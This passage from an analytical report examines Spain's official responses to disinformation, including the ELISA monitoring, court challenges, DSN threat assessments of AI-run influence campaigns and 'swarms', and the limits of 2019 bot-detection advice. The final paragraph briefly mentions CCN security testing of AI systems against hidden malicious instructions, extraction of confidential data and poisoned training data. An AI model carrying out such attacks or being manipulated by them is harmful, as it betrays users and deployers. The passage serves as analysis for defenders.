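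This reply answers the fear that officials will rule on individual news items, but it creates another problem. Ballesteros counted playing down some news and exaggerating other news as disinformation. Many partisan newspapers do this every day, and a fact-checker can't settle such a case. He did cite the EU's exclusion of honest errors, satire and clearly identified partisan news. That helps in obvious cases, but less with an anonymous site whose writers sincerely hold extreme views.

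A related complaint is that the Procedure never defines disinformation for its own purposes. The government quotes the European Commission's definition, which is close to the usual one but covers only "verifiably false or misleading" information. ARTICLE 19 noted that the text does not make this definition binding on Spanish officials or explain who verifies the information. It also questioned why security bodies should handle health misinformation, for example, and wanted them involved only when a campaign could seriously harm a specific national security interest.

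Many people were also uneasy about an intelligence service monitoring domestic websites. The official defence is that the CCN reads only public pages and can only report to the government. Both points matter, and ELISA is far less intrusive than tapping phones. However, because it uses only open sources, no judge supervises it. ARTICLE 19 found no clear provision for parliamentary or independent oversight of the monitoring tools or their results, and asked for independent supervision and public scrutiny of both. It also found no sign that the government had assessed how the monitoring affects free expression and privacy. The lack of oversight seems the strongest of the objections, because the government could fix it without giving up any capability it says it needs.

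The claim that the Procedure introduced censorship is much weaker. WSWS wrote that it allows the state to suppress internet content, but the text grants no such power. ARTICLE 19 welcomed the choice of public communication as the main response, and added that an administrative order of this kind could not serve as a legal basis for restricting speech. *Legal and criminal prosecution*, a study of the legal response to disinformation, presents the order as the only recent Spanish regulation on the subject, and says this is partly because free expression limits censorship.

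The EU went further in March 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when it banned broadcasts by RT and Sputnik and the European Commission told platforms to close their online channels. Cotino Hueso, the legal coordinator of an expert group that the DSN had convened, called this an extremely dangerous path and doubted the EU's legal authority to take it. He accepted that Spain may detect and counter foreign interference, but warned that errors or bias in how campaigns are labelled could lead to the removal of large amounts of lawful speech. He wanted civil society involved and enough transparency for outsiders to check the work. His warning also applies to a body that only monitors, if platforms or other authorities later act on its labels.

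### The Supreme Court case

Confilegal Editorial, a publishing company, challenged the order in the Supreme Court. The court's administrative chamber ruled on 18 October 2021, in case 384/2020. Confilegal evidently lost, because on 17 November it asked the Constitutional Court to protect its fundamental rights against the order and the judgment.

These dates come from the Tribunal Constitucional's *Auto 133/2022* (2022), a decision on a side issue. One of the Constitutional Court's judges, Enrique Arnaldo Alcubilla, had been indirectly involved in the matter in his earlier professional work, and the court accepted his withdrawal from the case on 18 October 2022. The appeal was still pending then, a year after the judgment. The decision does not give the Supreme Court's reasoning, so it leaves open whether the judges found the order compatible with free expression or rejected the challenge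 on narrower grounds.

The order remained in force. The official consolidated text shows no amendments, and a government text from March 2025 still cites it (BOE, 2025). But the case is a limited test of Spanish monitoring. The order Confilegal challenged does not mention ELISA, so a ruling that the order is lawful would not show that the CCN chooses or classifies websites fairly.

### The 2021 strategy and the expert forum

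The 2021 National Security Strategy was the first to list disinformation campaigns as a risk and threat to national security, according to the Departamento de Seguridad Nacional's *Foro contra las Campañas de Desinformación*. The prime minister brought forward the replacement of the 2017 strategy because of the pandemic (BOE, 2021). On 6 October 2020, the National Security Council agreed how to draft the new strategy and approved the Procedure.

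The 2017 strategy had already warned about disinformation and interference in elections, mainly as tools of hybrid action. The 2021 strategy listed disinformation campaigns as a separate threat. This made it easier to justify a separate national strategy, which the Council can approve under the 2015 National Security Law, but it did not give the CNI or the CCN any authority to restrict speech.

The strategy also called for cooperation between the public and private sectors. The DSN had already started on this in November 2020, when it responded to that month's criticism by announcing a forum with editors, journalists and communication experts. A group of experts worked in five teams from late 2020 to late 2021. Their book came out in September 2022 and is available on the website of the Asociación de la Prensa.

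The government made the arrangement permanent in 2022 by creating the Forum against Disinformation Campaigns in the Field of National Security. Six of its members come from public administration and ten from civil society, the press, universities and industry. Participants do not necessarily agree with all its published conclusions, so a forum paper is not a statement of government policy.

Outsiders have a majority in the forum, which studies disinformation and makes proposals, but no seat on the Permanent Commission, which receives ELISA's reports and assesses suspected campaigns. The commission's membership is the same as in 2020, so the press associations' original complaint still applies.

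## Deepfakes and AI-run campaigns in later assessments, to 2026

CCN-CERT gave deepfakes two short paragraphs in BP/13. Four years later, anyone could make synthetic images by typing a sentence, but the team still wrote little about them in its yearly threat report. The fuller Spanish accounts of AI in influence campaigns come from other bodies, mainly the DSN.

### The CCN-CERT's 2023 threat report

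The report, IA-35/23, came out in November 2023 and mostly covers 2022. The Centro Criptológico Nacional (2023) mentions the launch of ChatGPT and of tools that generate voice, images or video, such as the image generators Midjourney and DALL-E. It also wrongly lists Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, as a tool that imitates the human voice. Whisper turns speech into text. The CCN-CERT doesn't link any of these tools to disinformation.

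The CCN-CERT treats disinformation as part of the war in Ukraine and describes Russia combining it with physical attacks and cyberattacks on banks, news agencies and power substations. Its detailed accounts of Russian groups, however, are about computer break-ins. It says that Gamaredon, a group linked to Russia's FSB security service, works on influence operations among other things, but describes only the group's phishing, meaning emails that trick people into opening harmful files. Another group, APT28, sent out a document about "nuclear terrorism" that could pass for propaganda, but the CCN-CERT discusses it as bait for a program that stole data.

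The section on AI trends is also about computer security. Defenders use AI to spot unusual activity and support their analysts, while attackers use it to work faster and automate their methods. This focus suits a team whose legal task is to handle cyber incidents and is close to the position Candau took in parliament in 2018.

CCN-CERT added BP/30, on AI and cybersecurity, to its good-practice series in 2023. No 2024 or 2025 edition of the threat report appears in public searches, so the team's current view of AI-run campaigns may be more developed than in the 2023 text.

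### AI at three levels of a campaign

The Departamento de Seguridad Nacional's *Informe Anual de Seguridad Nacional 2025* (2026) covers the subject in much more detail. The National Security Council approved it on 21 April 2026, and it came out on 13 May, according to Williamson's *Spain names Russia as top threat while China ties deepen*. The CNI helped write it, so it may draw on the CCN's work, but the DSN doesn't identify which contributor supplied each claim.

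The DSN's main point is that AI now supports whole campaigns, where before it mostly produced content. It describes three levels:

- **Strategic:** analysing large amounts of data to find a society's weak points.
- **Tactical:** generating text, images and video, and choosing the best channels for them.
- **Operational:** coordinating groups of bots or AI agents, and adjusting the campaign as the audience reacts.

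These levels largely match the four steps in BP/13, which ran from finding a country's divisions to spreading stories with automated accounts. The main addition is live adjustment. In 2019, someone running a campaign had to notice that a story was failing and write another. An AI system could post ten versions of a rumour about contaminated water, drop the eight that nobody shared and rewrite the other two within the hour.

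The DSN also says that AI has allowed Russia to spread more disinformation by making it much easier to write, translate and distribute. That is plausible, and easier translation matters for a country like Spain, which the DSN considers a secondary target of Russia's hybrid activity. A campaign written for Germans takes very little work to reuse in Spanish. But the DSN gives no figures for the increase, and more messages don't necessarily reach more people.

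The DSN gives only one specific deepfake case, from Poland, where videos of false asylum seekers circulated around the 2025 presidential election. It doesn't say who made them or how many people saw them. It also says that deepfakes and cloned voices, which it calls "deepvoices", make deception more effective, but it cites no study and gives no Spanish example of either.

The report also includes a survey of 806 security experts, who put disinformation among the most serious threats to Spain. They rated its impact above 4 out of 5 and its probability close to 4. These scores show how worried the experts are, but they don't measure the effects of any campaign.

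### Are AI swarms already here?

The DSN describes the "appearance" of malicious AI swarms, in which many AI-run accounts coordinate and adapt to their audience. It says these accounts can keep up a coherent story and imitate human behaviour, which makes them harder to detect than older bots. It believes their purpose is to fabricate a social consensus.

The DSN names no source for this, but its wording closely resembles that of *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, published in *Science* in January 2026. A preprint had been public since May 2025, so the DSN could easily have used the paper.

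The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* describes the main danger as "synthetic consensus". People who see many apparently independent strangers agreeing may change their opinions, or their idea of what is normal. Suppose fifteen people discuss a planned refugee shelter in a neighbourhood forum. Twelve are AI personas with different jobs, writing styles and reasons for opposing it. The three real residents may conclude that almost everyone is against the shelter and keep quiet. The personas are harder to detect than accounts that post copied messages, because they can argue, concede a point and tell stories about their children.

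The article is largely a forecast. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst write that they "foresee" swarms, and the Max Planck Society describes what the next generation of influence operations "may" look like. The DSN presents these swarms as having already arrived.

AI agents can now work for long periods with little supervision, so a swarm is technically plausible. It is much less clear whether anyone has used one against Spain, and the DSN cites no case. A well-made swarm would be hard to find, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist, though that difficulty is not evidence that any do.

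### What is known about reach

OpenAI's reports on real influence campaigns, published since May 2024, are less alarming. They cover campaigns whose accounts the company banned for misusing its models. The first report included a Russian operation that used the models to write short political comments for Telegram. OpenAI found no meaningful increase in the audience of the campaigns it described. In August 2024 it banned accounts belonging to an Iranian operation that ran fake news websites. Most of the operation's social media posts that OpenAI identified had attracted little or no response.

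BP/13 had already described the kinds of fake accounts and disguised news outlets used in these campaigns. AI can make comments and articles cheaper to produce, but it doesn't bring them readers.

OpenAI's evidence covers only what people do with its own products, not what they do with models they download and run themselves. Both cases also date from 2024, and AI models have become much more capable since then.

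Spanish officials and lawmakers have cited broader claims with less support. The Congreso de los Diputados' *Informe de la Ponencia de análisis de las amenazas en el ciberespacio* (2026) cites some witnesses as saying that AI played a part in at least a third of the elections held worldwide between late 2023 and early 2024. The report gives no source for the figure, and the hearings took place behind closed doors. The figure might include elections in which AI's only part was one fake recording that hardly anyone heard.

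The Ministerio del Interior's *Plan Estratégico Integral sobre Cibercriminalidad, Ciberseguridad y Desinformación* (2026) says that disinformation has had a significant, proven impact on elections in the EU. It cites Romania, which had to repeat its 2024 presidential election, but calls Russian interference there only "possible". The repeat election was a serious consequence, but it doesn't show how many votes the campaign changed.

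### Torre-Pacheco, July 2025

The DSN makes its strongest causal claim about Torre-Pacheco, a town in the south-eastern region of Murcia where violence broke out in July 2025. It says that online activity about illegal immigration increased before the violence escalated, and concludes that there was a "direct correlation" between saturation on social networks and the danger to public safety.

The Departamento de Seguridad Nacional publishes no data to support this. It doesn't say how many posts there were, how many would have been normal, how long before the violence they appeared or how much of the activity was false. It mentions neither AI nor a foreign state in connection with the case.

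Even if the DSN has the order right, the posts may not have caused the violence. The Interior Ministry notes that hate speech repeatedly appears around public safety incidents that cause alarm. Such an incident could anger people both online and in the street, and the online reaction would usually come first because posting takes seconds. People who had already decided to use violence might also have gone online to organise it, in which case the posts would have helped them act without changing their minds.

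A better test would compare Torre-Pacheco with places where online hostility rose just as sharply and nobody was hurt. If there are fifty such surges a year and violence follows one of them, a surge is a poor predictor. Messages naming a time and place to gather would be much stronger evidence of a causal link, if there were also evidence that the attackers had read them. Police may still want to watch for surges, because a warning sign can be useful even when it isn't the cause. CCN-CERT was more careful about causation in BP/13, which accepted that effects on behaviour are very hard to prove.

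### The 2019 advice after generative AI

In a survey that the broadcaster RTVE reported in 2025, about 40 per cent of Spaniards said they couldn't tell a hoax from a true story. BP/13 was meant to help such people, but generative AI has weakened much of its advice, especially the seven signs of a bot.

| Sign of a bot in BP/13 | How useful it is against an AI-run account |
|---|---|
| No identifiable real person | Weaker: AI can supply a face, a life story and a posting history |
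| Unusually high activity | Weaker: an operator can divide the posts among more accounts |
| Few followers, or followers that look like bots | Some use: new accounts still need an audience, but AI accounts can follow each other convincingly |
| No conversation with other users | Little use: AI can reply to anyone |
| No original content | Little use: AI can write every post afresh |
| Few subjects | Weaker: AI can also chat about football or cooking |
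| Few sources | Some use: a campaign may still need to promote its own websites |

The account @ivan226622, which BP/13 used as an example, averaged about 320 messages a day. Eight AI-run accounts could match that total with 40 messages each, all below the guide's threshold of 50. Each could also have its own personality and never repeat another's words.

Coordination is harder to hide because accounts in the same campaign have to promote the same ideas, often at the same time. They may also share links or have similar creation dates. The Max Planck Society recommends looking for statistically unlikely agreement. If 200 accounts with no visible connection all take up an obscure complaint about postal voting within ten minutes, the pattern is suspicious even when every message is different.

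Ordinary readers can't do this kind of analysis because it requires data on many accounts. Platforms have that data, and researchers can collect some of it. Both have to avoid mistaking real movements for false ones. Party members, trade unionists and football fans often post about the same thing at once, sometimes because an organiser has asked them to. Evidence of coordination therefore justifies investigating who runs the accounts but doesn't prove deception.

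Reverse image search looks for copies that are already online, so it returns nothing for a newly generated image. It also returns nothing for a genuine photograph taken ten minutes ago, so a reader who treats "no results" as evidence that an image is real or fake can be misled.

The method still works on a reused synthetic image, and it may work on an altered version of a real photograph that is available online. The same is true of the video tools that BP/13 recommends, but they don't help with a video of an asylum seeker who never existed.

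Searching for a headline is also less reliable now that a campaign can publish twenty differently worded versions of the same story. The Interior Ministry describes large networks of websites that imitate real news outlets and attract readers with advertisements. It is safer to go directly to the website of an outlet the reader already knows.

The CCN-CERT's simplest advice, not to share unverified material, has held up best because it doesn't depend on spotting a fake. It is most useful early in an emergency. The DSN describes how people publish speculation, platforms amplify it, and then videos that look like eyewitness accounts make it seem true. Someone who waits a few hours before sharing such a video gives officials and journalists time to check it.

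### Spain's response and the CCN's part in it

The government has been preparing a national strategy against disinformation campaigns since March 2025, when it published the drafting procedure as Order PJC/248/2025. The Permanent Commission against Disinformation is responsible for the text and works through a technical group. The strategy was unfinished when the National Security Council approved the DSN's report in April 2026. The CCN can contribute to this work indirectly because its parent, the CNI, sits on the commission.

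The DSN's expert forum also contributes studies and proposals. Its work for 2024 reused BP/13's idea of "guest stars", but the CCN-CERT was involved only as a cited source. In 2025 the foreign ministry hosted a forum conference on disinformation in Spanish, and the DSN wants more work on how campaigns use emotional terms and polarising labels in the language. This research is sensible because a false story about Spanish politics may depend on a phrase that a detection tool trained mainly on English would miss.

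The Interior Ministry drew up its own plan with its security bodies, the regional police forces and the public prosecutor's computer crime unit. The ministry doesn't list the CCN among the participants. According to the Departamento de Seguridad Nacional's *Informe Anual de Seguridad Nacional 2024* (2025), which the ministry cites, cyberattacks, hybrid threats and disinformation share technical structures. The ministry plans to monitor social networks for all three. But it measures the success of this monitoring by a list of the software its staff use, so it could meet its target without detecting any campaigns.

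The plan also openly addresses disinformation by Spaniards. The ministry argues that domestic campaigns can do more damage than foreign ones, because the people behind them know the country's history and ideals better, and that hostile states can then amplify the campaigns. The concern is reasonable, but it brings the police closer to ordinary political argument. The objections to the CCN's monitoring of domestic websites apply here too, although the ministry says the state must guarantee free expression.

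For individual users, the most practical proposal is a public tool for identifying AI-generated audio, video and images. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, was developing it in 2025 and planned to have it ready in 2026. The DSN gives no accuracy figures, and even a good detector could mislead people if most of the material they checked was genuine. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of synthetic clips and wrongly flags 5 per cent of real ones. If users submit 10,000 clips, of which 100 are synthetic, it will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only about one in six flagged clips will be synthetic.

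Even a correct detection result wouldn't show whether a clip is misleading. A charity might use an AI voice to read accurate information, while a campaign might put a false caption on a genuine photograph. A wrong result could also help a politician dismiss a real recording as a deepfake.

Other public bodies are working on detecting coordination between accounts, the sign of an influence campaign that generative AI has weakened least. The Spanish National Research Council (CSIC) is developing ways to detect networks of coordinated bots early. Spain has less control over the largest platforms, which hold the best data, because under the EU's Digital Services Act only the European Commission supervises their duties to deal with systemic risks such as disinformation. The Spanish regulator, the CNMC, can refer cases to the Commission and to the regulator in the country where the platform is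 based.

Parliament's report of February 2026 calls disinformation a first-order strategic threat and says that generative AI can produce false content on an industrial scale, but none of its listed recommendations mentions disinformation. The choice of witnesses may partly explain this. Twelve of the 23 came from technology companies and infrastructure operators, and none represented a fact-checking organisation. The DSN's director gave evidence, but nobody from the CCN did.

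The Congreso de los Diputados nevertheless recommends more staff and resources for the state's cybersecurity bodies, "especially" the CCN. It also wants a programme to establish, with reasonable certainty, who is behind a cyberattack. That could help with influence operations that begin with a hack, but the recommendation doesn't cover campaigns that use only posts and websites.

The CCN's workload is another reason for it to concentrate on computer security. The CCN-CERT handled 211,478 incidents in 2025, about 19 per cent more than the roughly 177,000 that parliament's report gives for 2024. The DSN's chapter on disinformation doesn't mention the CCN, the CCN-CERT or ELISA. The CCN's AI work appears in the chapter on cybersecurity, where the DSN says the CCN is developing a method for testing whether AI systems are secure. The tests cover attacks such as hiding malicious instructions in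 a system's input, extracting confidential information and corrupting training data. They could help a ministry choose a safer chatbot, but they wouldn't stop someone from using a secure chatbot to write propaganda.
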